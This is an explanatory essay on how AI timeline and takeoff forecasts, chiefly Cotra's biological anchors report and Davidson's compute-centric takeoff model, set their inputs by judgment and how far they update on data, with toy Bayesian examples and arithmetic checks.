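# Why AI timeline and takeoff models propagate priors without updating on data

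## What does it mean to propagate a prior instead of updating it?

An AI timeline model estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as being able to do most human work. A takeoff model estimates how fast AI will improve around and after such a point. In both, the modeler lists the quantities the answer depends on, such as the computation the milestone requires and the yearly growth in the computation developers can afford. Nobody knows the exact values, so the modeler assigns probabilities to a range of values for each quantity, and a computer calculates the resulting range of dates.

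The best-known examples are Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which estimates the required computation by comparison with brains and evolution, and Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric takeoff model. Both have shaped expectations in research, industry and government, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction. The review adds that nobody has systematically replicated either model. A figure like "a 10% chance by 2031" can express either what the modeler's opinions about the inputs jointly imply or what the modeler believed after comparing the whole model with observations. Readers who mistake the first for the second overestimate the evidence behind the figure.

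### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Take a newcomer to a town who does not know whether the bus runs every 10 minutes or every 30, and who gives each possibility a 50% chance. Those two probabilities are her prior, a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before she takes a given set of data into account. She walks to the stop at a random moment, and a bus comes within 5 minutes. If buses run every 10 minutes, the chance of that was 1/2. If they run every 30, it was 1/6. These two numbers are the likelihood: the probability of what she observed, for each value that the unknown might have. (They do not add up to 1, and need not, since they are not probabilities of the timetables.)

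Bayes' rule combines the two. She multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood, which gives 1/4 for the frequent bus and 1/12 for the rare one. The frequent bus is now three times as probable as the rare one, so she should believe in it with 75% confidence. That is her posterior, the distribution over the unknown after she has combined the prior with the likelihood. In general form, with θ for the unknown inputs and y for the data:

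p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

The term p(y) is the same for every θ and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) omits it and states that the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

Suppose she never goes to the stop. She can still use her prior to forecast the chance that a bus would come within 5 minutes, which is half of 1/2 plus half of 1/6, or 1/3. She has propagated her uncertainty about the timetable into uncertainty about her wait. The arithmetic is right, but her belief about the timetable is still 50–50. If she had seen the one bus and repeated the calculation with her posterior, her forecast for the next trip would have been 5/12, or about 42%.

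In symbols, with T for the outcome of interest, propagation is

p(T) = ∫ p(T | θ) p(θ) dθ

and no y appears in it anywhere. With many inputs the integral rarely has a neat solution, so modelers approximate it by forward simulation, also known as the Monte Carlo method. The computer draws a value for every input from its prior, computes the outcome, stores it, and repeats this thousands of times.

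Ordinary statistics uses both propagation and updating. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) divides Bayesian analysis into three steps: set up a model with its parameters, data, prior and likelihood; compute the posterior from the observed data; and check the fit, returning to the first step if it is poor. Statisticians often run the model forward before fitting it, and *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes this as a test of whether the simulated behavior agrees with what subject experts know. A modeler who publishes the forward run as the result has not computed a posterior or checked the fit, and often has never written down a likelihood.

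### A toy model, run forward

A model with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Its numbers are invented, and nobody should read a forecast into them.

Computer scientists count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a program that needs half the operations for the same result counts double. In the toy model the largest training run used 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute in 2020, and that figure grows by g orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) a year. The milestone arrives when the largest run reaches R, the training requirement. The year of arrival is then

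T = 2020 + (log₁₀ R − 24) / g

The modeler knows neither R nor g and puts a prior on each:

log₁₀ R ~ normal(34, 4)

g ~ normal(0.5, 0.2)

The first number in each bracket is the center of a bell curve, and the second is its standard deviation. About two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the center. So the modeler's central guess is that the milestone takes 10³⁴ FLOP, with about a two-thirds chance that it takes between 10³⁰ and 10³⁸. The central guess for growth is about threefold a year, with about a two-thirds chance that it is between twofold and fivefold.

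At the central values, the gap is 10 OOM and the largest run grows by half an OOM a year, so it closes the gap in 20 years, in 2040. Each extra OOM in the requirement R delays arrival by 1/g, or 2 years, so a standard deviation of 4 OOM in R contributes 8 years of uncertainty. A small change in g shifts the date by (log₁₀ R − 24)/g², or 40 years per unit of g, so a standard deviation of 0.2 in g also contributes 8 years. Because the priors are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the date is √(64 + 64) ≈ 11.3 years. To first order, R and g each account for half of the variance in the date.

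Engineers call this kind of accounting "sensitivity analysis." *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes the full version, which splits the variance of a model's output into a share for each input and further shares for their interactions. The result helps a modeler decide which input to study next but contains no information about that input's value.

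The first-order figures treat a nonlinear formula as a straight line. Slow growth delays the milestone more than fast growth hastens it. With R at its center, g = 0.3 gives 2053 and g = 0.7 gives 2034. A forward simulation captures this asymmetry. One draw might pair 10³¹ FLOP with g = 0.3 and give 2043, and the next might pair 10³⁸ with g = 0.4 and give 2055. Over many draws, the median stays at 2040, the 10th percentile is 2029 and the 90th is 2065. The chance of arrival by 2030 is 13.2%.

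In about 0.6% of the draws, R is below 10²⁴, which would mean that the milestone happened before 2020. The forward run keeps these draws, even though everyone knows the milestone had not happened by then. Removing them would be a small first update.

Running more draws makes a simulation's estimates more precise but adds no evidence about when AI will arrive. With 100 draws, the estimated chance of arrival by 2030 will typically miss 13.2% by about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 draws the typical miss is about a third of a point, and with a million it is negligible. The extra draws reduce only sampling noise, the error in approximating a distribution that the priors had already fixed. The modeler can confirm this by looking at the stored values of log₁₀ R instead of the dates. However many draws are run, those values keep the average of 34 and standard deviation of 4 that the prior specified.

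A forward run is still useful, because people are bad at seeing what their assumptions imply in combination. Gelman and colleagues give an example with a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, in which several characteristics of a case each push the answer one way or the other. They put the same mild-looking prior on the effect of every characteristic and simulated 1,000 datasets. With 2 characteristics, the share of "yes" answers varied widely across datasets, but with 15 it clustered near 0% and 100%. Vague assumptions about each effect had combined into a very strong assumption about the outcome, which nobody had intended. Timeline models with many inputs run the same risk, and a modeler who simulates from the prior can catch it. But the modeler learns only about their own assumptions this way. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) makes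 the same distinction. Its early checks use only data that the analyst has simulated, and the last one uses the real data to test whether the model can reproduce them.

### Four ways to use data, or not

"This model ignores the data" is a common complaint about forward simulations, and it merges several situations that differ a good deal.

A modeler may set an input's distribution by judgment, without using data, and this is common in fields far from AI. Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues (2018) report in *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* that nuclear engineers had mostly relied on "expert opinion" for the uncertain inputs of their reactor simulations, and had long considered this reasonable. Wu and colleagues object that such choices are subjective and can be inconsistent with one another. Nuclear engineers have laboratory measurements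 at least some of the time, so the habit doesn't need a special explanation such as the strangeness of forecasting AI.

Another modeler makes an input-by-input estimate, setting one input from its own data, outside the model. In the toy case, an analyst could collect the sizes of the largest training runs from 2010 to 2020, fit a line through their logarithms, and use its slope and margin of error as the distribution for g. Such a model does not ignore evidence, and the analyst may well have used Bayes' rule on the data. If the measurements bear on g alone, and the modeler's opinions about g and R are independent, then fitting the whole model at once would give the same answer for g with more effort. The method falls short when an observation depends on several inputs together, because it can't be used to set any one of them separately.

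A rough adjustment by hand is harder to classify. The modeler notices that a distribution conflicts with some known fact and shifts it by an amount that seems right. Cotra did this with one of her estimates of the training requirement. She moved it upward partly because transformative AI had not yet arrived, according to the summary of her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The direction of such a shift can match what Bayes' rule would give, but without a likelihood the modeler can't calculate how large the shift should be. Two careful people with the same prior and the same fact may shift by quite different amounts, and a third person would have no way to check either.

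That leaves the joint fit, in which the modeler estimates all inputs together so that the model as a whole matches observations. The usual starting point, which Collins and colleagues trace to work by Kennedy and O'Hagan in 2001, is an equation for each observation i:

z(xᵢ) = y(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here xᵢ stands for the known conditions of the observation (in a timeline model, most naturally the year), z is the measurement, and y is the model's output under those conditions if the inputs have the values θ. The term δ is the gap between the model and the world that would remain even with perfect inputs, and ε is measurement error. Once the modeler has assumed a distribution for the error, the equation gives a likelihood, which can be used to update the prior by Bayes' rule. However, a mismatch between model and measurement can come from wrong inputs or from a wrong model. Collins and colleagues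 warn that the data alone cannot separate θ from δ, so the modeler needs a fairly tight prior on at least one of them.

Even in a perfect toy model, a joint fit may settle little about each input. Suppose someone in the future learns only that the milestone was reached in 2040. That date fits a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP with g = 0.5, 10³⁰ with g = 0.3, and 10³⁸ with g = 0.7 equally well. Statisticians call an input identifiable if the available data can narrow down its value. Here the date pins down the ratio of the gap to the growth rate, but it narrows R and g by only about 30% each. It also makes R and g dependent, so anyone who later measured g would also know R. A forward run can never produce such a link between inputs that the modeler drew independently.

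Modelers can also fit all inputs together without Bayes' rule, by searching for the one combination that comes closest to the data. Wu and colleagues warn that several combinations may fit about equally well and the search will return only one. For the 2040 date, it might return 10³⁰ FLOP and slow growth without showing that 10³⁸ FLOP and fast growth would fit as well.

Forward simulation is still a reasonable method, and any forecast of a future date has to end with a forward run. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025), a review of models that simulate cells or patients one by one, describes the best practice as constraining the inputs with data first and then propagating the remaining uncertainty. The input distributions are what matter, and a single timeline model may take its growth rate from a measured trend, its training requirement from judgment,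 and its lower tail from a manual correction. The complaint that these models ignore data therefore has to be checked for each input.

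## How did the biological anchors report set its inputs?

Cotra (2020) made two calculations in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute. She defined a transformative model as a single AI system that, once many copies are at work, makes the economy grow about ten times faster than it does now.

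### From the brain to a training requirement

Four of her six estimates of the requirement use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the computation the model performs in one subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A larger model needs more examples to learn from, and K × Pᵅ is the number it needs. H is the length of each example in subjective seconds. The formula multiplies the number of examples by their length and by the computation per subjective second.

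The estimate of F starts from the brain's computing power. Cotra's colleague Carlsmith (2020) had investigated this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, and Cotra took about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as her central figure. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview by Filan (2021), she explained that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which fires about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to 1 to 10 FLOP. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the computation inside neurons would dominate the total only if each neuron did more than a thousand times as much as each synapse. Biologists can count synapses and record how often they fire, but the FLOP equivalent of one firing is a judgment, and Cotra acknowledged that many people expect such a complicated organ to be doing more.

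She then multiplied by ten, which gave 10¹⁶ for F. She thought a transformative model might save one order of magnitude because it would not need every human ability, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolved ones. Her examples were cameras compared with eyes, and solar panels, which convert sunlight better than leaves but cost far more to make. The factor of ten is pure judgment. By her reckoning, raising F by one order of magnitude raises the training requirement by about two, because a model that computes more also has more parameters and so needs more examples.

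To estimate the parameter count P, Cotra started from the observation that existing neural networks mostly perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they process. She relied on judgment for the rest. She guessed that a transformative model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, based on the speed of speech, human reaction times and the firing rate of synapses. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, toward the high end because developers would want to keep the parameter count down, which gave 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

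K and α come from a scaling law, which relates the size of a model to the amount of data needed to train it. According to Epoch AI, Cotra derived her values from machine learning theory and experimental results. The full calculation uses a distribution for each, but a worked example in the report uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. These are the only inputs to the formula that draw on measurements of how AI systems learn. But Cotra had to extrapolate from existing models to one with hundreds of trillions of parameters, and the further the scaling law is extrapolated, the more a small error in the exponent α matters.

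H, the effective horizon length, was Cotra's "biggest source of uncertainty." It is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. But a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years. Finding out which of two similar models learns better might take equally long. Developers might find shortcuts, though, such as training a model to imitate experts. Cotra considered any value from one second to several years plausible.

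A small side model in her report shows how much the average horizon depends on intuition. Suppose a share q of the training data goes to one-second tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to ten-second tasks, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if q = 0.8 and 4.4 years if q = 0.2. She had no data to determine q, and after many discussions she remained very uncertain which general picture was right.

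With H at about nine hours, the central values give 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)⁰·⁸, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median for a horizon range centered on nine hours is 3 × 10³⁴. The two figures need not agree exactly because she ran the formula with whole distributions, and a factor of seven is small over a range this wide.

### Six anchors and their weights

Because H was so uncertain, Cotra divided its range, in her words "somewhat arbitrarily", into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale and treated each as a separate hypothesis. Three other hypotheses use biology in different ways.

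| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation over 32 years, raised by 3 OOM | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Formula, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Formula, P from the size of the human genome, H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Formula, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
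| Long horizon | Formula, H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement larger still | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor combines a biological measurement with a judgment. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI systems need much more experience than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. Cotra could have defended a factor of a hundred or ten thousand about as well, and she gave the result a spread of about 5 orders of magnitude.

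Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁵ FLOP per second, which gives a central estimate of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She assumed that the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. She spent less time on this anchor than on any other. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* later used the energy Earth receives from the sun to calculate an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's central estimate. Their figure is also rough, but it shows that researchers can check even this input against independent physical evidence.

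The weights are judgments throughout. Cotra first decided that there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor or something cheaper would suffice, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or something cheaper would. Then she divided up the rest. She thought 75% would be defensible in place of the 90%, and could see how someone might say one third in place of the 80%. Differences of that size would change the forecast a great deal. (Epoch AI's summary lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, the reverse of the weights in Cotra's text.)

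Observations influenced these numbers, but not through a formula. For example, Cotra considered a system that learns new video games as quickly as a person, which she assumed would need a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size. If the neural network anchors are right, training it would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so its absence is unsurprising. On the genome anchor's assumptions, training would have cost only about $2 million, and researchers had been trying to build such a system without success. Cotra called this substantial evidence against the genome anchor. How far it should shift the weights depends on the ratio between the probabilities of that absence under each anchor. Cotra did not state this ratio, but she gave the genome anchor a weight of 10%.

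### What developers could afford

The report uses three more inputs, including the price of computation and spending on training, to convert a training requirement into a date. Epoch AI reports that Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, roughly in line with the trend at the time. That rate is a measured trend, but her limit of six orders of magnitude on the total improvement is a judgment. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. This ceiling is also a judgment, which she supported with precedents such as the Manhattan Project.

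Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress partly on data and partly on judgment. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her section on it at length. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress toward a transformative model would be slower, because researchers can optimize directly for a well-defined benchmark but not for a task no machine has yet performed. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, which cut the yearly improvement from about 68% to between 26% and 41%. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and that some readers would want to adjust the other way. Later measurements of much faster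 progress suggest they should have.

After 2025, the three trends together add about 0.4 OOM of effective compute a year. Each extra OOM in the training requirement delays the date by about two and a half years, and by more once spending reaches its ceiling. The step from the short-horizon to the medium-horizon anchor rests on a judgment about H, and it delays the date by roughly nine years.

Cotra gave these trends single values instead of distributions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that this makes the model overconfident, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes with approval. The simulation includes her uncertainty about the training requirement but treats the rates of progress as known. The equivalent in the toy model above would be to fix g at 0.5, which would remove half of the variance in the date. The inputs with the most data behind them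 therefore had no uncertainty, and a joint fit could not have adjusted them.

### The one update

Cotra did check her distributions against one observation, that nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much computation, or even a few orders of magnitude more, were enough to train a transformative model, she would have expected some company to have done so already and profited from it. Yet the lifetime anchor gave a substantial probability to requirements that low.

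To "loosely approximate a Bayesian update," she reduced the probability of low requirements and rescaled each anchor's distribution so that it again added up to 100%. If C is the training requirement, the fraction of its probability that survives is

w(C) = 0 for C below 10²³

w(C) = (log₁₀ C − 23) / 4 for C between 10²³ and 10²⁷

w(C) = 1 for C above 10²⁷

A requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, keeps half of its probability. At AlphaStar's price per operation, a run of that size would have cost about $100 million, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP about $10 billion.

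Cotra's procedure is closer to Bayes' rule than a shift by eye. If w(C) is read as the probability that nobody would have built a transformative model by 2020 given a requirement of C, then it is a likelihood and her procedure is exactly Bayes' rule. On this reading, Cotra was certain that some company would have spent $1 million, thought there was a 50% chance that one would have spent $100 million, and did not expect anyone to have spent $10 billion. The update is loose because she chose the curve's end points and shape from a general sense of what companies would pay for, without a model of how they invest. The curve also describes only 2020, so anyone repeating the update a few years later would have to draw a new one.

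The truncation removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The other anchors lost less than 5% each. The lifetime anchor's median rose from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

### What Bayes' rule would do to the weights

Rescaling each distribution separately leaves out part of the evidence. An anchor that put 30% of its probability on requirements now ruled out fits the world worse than an anchor that lost almost nothing, so it should also lose weight to its rivals. Cotra makes this point herself. For anchor i, with distribution pᵢ(C), the share of probability kept is

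kᵢ = ∫ w(C) pᵢ(C) dC

which is the likelihood averaged over everything that anchor considers possible. Bayes' rule then gives

new weightᵢ = old weightᵢ × kᵢ / Σⱼ (old weightⱼ × kⱼ)

This calculation uses the published weights as the old ones and treats the anchors that lost less than 5% as unchanged. The lifetime anchor's weight falls from 5% to 5 × 0.7 = 3.5%, and the short horizon's falls from 20% to 20 × 0.9 = 18%. The total therefore falls from 100% to 96.5%. Dividing each weight by that total gives the lifetime anchor 3.6% and the short horizon 18.7%, and raises the medium horizon from 30% to 31.1%.

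Cotra wrote that she would take the lost probability into account when assigning weights. She then assigned round numbers and gave her reasons in prose, without applying this rule. Applying the rule to her numbers may therefore count the same evidence twice. If they already include the update, running the rule backwards gives the lifetime anchor a weight of 6.8% before the update. In either direction, the evidence changes no weight by more than about two percentage points.

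The lifetime anchor's 5% weight must therefore come mostly from something other than the rule. If she had started with an equal 15% on each of the six anchors, the rule would have left the lifetime anchor with about 11%. The rest of the reduction came from her other objections, mainly that machines need many more examples than people to learn a comparable task. Those objections may well be right, but the report assigns no likelihood to them, so a reader who accepts them all still can't derive the 5%.

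When assigning the weights, Cotra describes the argument from the absence of transformative AI as "almost a factor of ~2" against the lifetime anchor, but the truncation she describes removes only 30% of the anchor's probability, which is a factor of about 1.4. The truncation affects only values below 10²⁷ FLOP, the anchor's median before the update, so deleting all of them would have given a factor of exactly 2. Her text does not explain the larger figure, which may be a generous rounding or a leftover from a version with a sharper cutoff. The discrepancy hardly matters for the forecast, since a factor of 2 would put the lifetime anchor's weight before the update at 9.3% instead of 6.8%.

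### The dates, and the case for subjective distributions

Epoch AI reports that the combined forecast gives transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2031. The median is 2052 according to Epoch AI and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, but 2053 in a later retrospective on the same blog, which does not comment on the change. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The figure for 2100 could not have exceeded 90% whatever the trends did, because she judged there was a 10% chance that none of the anchors would suffice, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

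Cotra defended wide, subjective distributions as a correction to how people talked about AI timelines. In her interview with Filan, she said one camp believed a computer as powerful as the brain was already cheap, so human-level AI could come any day. The other believed current methods would never get there and put it some 70 years off. She thought people knew too little to justify clustering at these extremes. Her anchors were meant to make the case for dates in between, by giving reasons why training might cost far more than running one brain-sized computer and still become affordable within decades. Her distribution for the training compute requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and she said people should remain very uncertain after reading the report. She wrote that the weights on the anchors depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person."

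This is a good argument for starting with a wide prior, but not for leaving it unchanged, since the same observation generally moves a wide prior further than a narrow one. Cotra did update on the most obvious observation available to her, that transformative AI did not yet exist. The effect was small because only two of her anchors put much probability on requirements that developers could already afford.

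## How did the compute-centric takeoff model set its inputs?

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson adopted Cotra's distribution for the training requirement and estimated how fast AI would improve on the way there. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Takeoff is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year.

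According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch coded the Full Takeoff Model, ran the simulations and built a website where anyone can change the inputs.

### Distance, speed and feedback

The effective compute E of the largest training run is a product of three quantities:

E = S × H × D

S is the efficiency of the software, H is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and D is the number of dollars spent. Because the three multiply, their growth rates add:

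g(E) = g(S) + g(H) + g(D)

Davidson calls the distance that AI must cover during takeoff the effective FLOP gap. It is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) between the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform 20% of tasks and the amount needed to train AGI. His central guess was 4 OOMs. If human investment alone drove progress, he expected effective compute to grow by about half an OOM a year, so takeoff would last about 8 years.

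The full model replaces that constant speed with two mechanisms. The first is research with diminishing returns, which Davidson took from growth economics. Each doubling of cumulative research doubles the output r times, so for software

g(S) = r × g(cumulative software research)

and hardware follows the same rule with its own r. His central values were 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware. They imply that each successive doubling of software efficiency takes about 74% more research than the one before, and each doubling of FLOP per dollar about 14% more.

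The second mechanism is automation. Suppose AI takes over a share x of tasks. People move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, and with unlimited AI the multiplier rises to

1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that describes how badly the remaining human tasks hold everything else back. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 makes the exponent 3, so automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8. The full model lowers these figures somewhat, because some tasks need machines or computing experiments that no amount of AI labor can replace.

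At each time step, the computer calculates E, looks up the share of tasks that AI can now automate, and raises research and economic output accordingly. Faster research raises S and H, and a richer economy spends more on training, which raises D. The computer then uses all three to calculate the next value of E. Davidson also assumed that investors and governments would "wake up" to AI's potential once it could automate about 6% of tasks, so investment grows faster from that point. With his best-guess inputs, modeling human investment in more detail lengthened takeoff from 8 years to 12, and adding automation then shortened it to 5.

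### Measured, borrowed and guessed

Davidson ranks the training requirement as the input that matters most for takeoff speed. He raised Cotra's values by one order of magnitude because AGI is harder to build than transformative AI, and he cut the probability of needing more computation than evolution did from 10% to 4%. The resulting median is about 10³⁶ FLOP. This input therefore comes mainly from anchors and weights that Cotra chose largely by judgment.

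The research returns are arguably the inputs best grounded in data. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimated each return separately by dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of cumulative research spending. FLOP per dollar for graphics processors grew by 28% a year between 2006 and 2022, while cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew by 5.4% a year, which gives a return of r = 5.2. (His growth rates are continuously compounded.) The same method gives 7.1 for hardware from 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 from 2008 to 2018.

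For software, Davidson used the same study of image classifiers as Cotra, in which efficiency grew by 52% a year. Like her, he assumed slower progress toward AGI, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, or growing about 28% a year. He based his value of 1.25 for r on that slower rate. With the measured rate and the same growth in research, r would have been about 2.3, so a judgment nearly halved an input that appears to come from measurements. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by 2 to 5 years.

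Davidson called his figures for future investment "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data." To estimate how fast the world could expand spending on chips, he looked at the revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, munitions production in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He drew a range of growth rates from each and averaged the midpoints to get 22% a year. The underlying numbers are real measurements of other things, and applying them to a future surge in AI spending relies entirely on judgment.

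He had even less evidence for estimating the effective FLOP gap. He listed eight considerations and gave each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Lowers that limit | 3 |
| Some tasks need longer training horizons | Over 5 OOM | 2 |
| Differences in difficulty between domains | About 5 OOM | 4 |
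| Improvement with scale within a domain | About 5 OOM | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | About 3 OOM | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 OOM | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller | 4 |

The IQ estimate starts from studies that link a 10% larger brain to about 4.5 extra IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 such steps, or about 110 points, which is enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson assumed that AI models would gain as much from size as human brains do. Training compute rises with the square of a model's size, so ten times the size means a hundred times the compute, or 2 OOM. He described the extrapolation as heroic. His estimate from language models was no more certain. GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOM more effective compute than GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size would cross the gap.

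Davidson based his best guess partly on a weighted average of an adjusted version of this table. Under his weights, the four considerations with a numerical best guess average 4.0 OOM, with the IQ estimate taken as 2.5. But averaging them assumes they are unbiased measurements of one quantity, and Davidson thought the two brain comparisons were too low because AI will be far better at some tasks than at others. A likelihood would have to account for that bias. He considered anything from 1 to 8 OOM plausible and wrote that the evidence could only "weakly inform" the choice.

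### A slip in the upper limit

The most heavily weighted consideration is a piece of arithmetic. In 2022 the largest known training run, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, and AI that can perform 20% of tasks still lies ahead, then the gap must be smaller than

log₁₀(10³⁶ / (3 × 10²⁴)) ≈ 11.5 OOM

Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy has 7.5 OOM at this point, while the *Takeoff speeds report* has 12, which is the correct figure rounded up. The 7.5 must be a mistake, because Davidson then tightens the limit to 9 OOM, which would be looser than 7.5. He may have measured the distance to 10³² FLOP, his central requirement for 20% of tasks, which is 7.5 OOM away. The error doesn't appear to have affected the model, since his table of evidence uses 9 and his plausible range extends to 8.

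The two correct limits have different support. Given the training requirement, the limit of 11.5 follows from the size of an actual training run. The limit of 9 also depends on Davidson's opinion that a run about 300 times larger would still not be enough for 20% of tasks.

### The curve between the milestones

The training requirement R and the gap G (in OOMs) fix the compute needed for 100% and for 20% of tasks. The model also needs a value for every other share, and the code generates one by a fixed rule:

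log₁₀ C(x) = log₁₀ R − k(x) × G

Here C(x) is the effective compute needed to automate a share x of tasks. The multiplier k is 0 for all tasks, 0.57 for half of them, 1 for 20%, 1.21 for 10%, 1.36 for 5% and 1.5 for the easiest, with linear interpolation between these values. In the central case, automation begins at 10³⁰ FLOP, reaches 5% at about 4 × 10³⁰ and reaches 20% at 10³². The multipliers are constants, so the simulation never varies them.

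According to one published critique, which Davidson commented on before it appeared, this rule has odd consequences. Suppose someone comes to believe that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than she had thought, and changes no other belief. She raises R to 10³⁹ and G to 7, which keeps the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³². But the requirement for 5% of tasks falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹, because the rule stretches the whole curve. The model then predicts that investors wake up about two and a half years earlier, although she has learned nothing about easy tasks.

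The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements below 20% no longer depend on the gap. In the same example, investors then wake up at the same time as before, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson replied that if tasks bunch together above the 20% mark, they should, other things being equal, bunch together below it too. That is a reasonable prior, but he had also written that he expected the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. The rule makes it less than half as large, so the code doesn't match his stated view. Correcting this in the critic's version shortened the timeline by a little over two years.

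A shift of about two years is large compared with a typical takeoff of three years, though smaller than the effect of the training requirement. The critic's broader objection is harder to settle by changing code. Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner, because weaker systems have more time to speed up research. This follows if only the gap widens. But whatever widens the gap might also make it harder for AI to substitute for human researchers, and the critic found inputs of that kind for which a slower takeoff goes with later AGI. Fitting the inputs to data would not fix such an error, because it would lie in the model's structure.

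### Draws that contradict the present

For the simulation, Davidson gave each input a conservative, a central and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fall between the conservative and central values and half between the central and aggressive ones, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so no draw falls outside the range. (In the instructions for the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the outer values are instead the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put 10% of draws outside the range.) The training requirement instead follows the adjusted distribution from Cotra. Davidson also built in correlations, for example between high training requirements and large gaps.

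Some combinations are still impossible. If AGI needs 10²⁸ FLOP and the gap is 5 OOM, then AI that can perform 20% of tasks needs only 10²³ FLOP, which developers had passed by 2022. Davidson rejects any draw that implies AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. The 1% limit has a rough basis in data. He puts the value of automating 1% of cognitive tasks at about $500 billion a year, while estimates of the AI market's size ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion.

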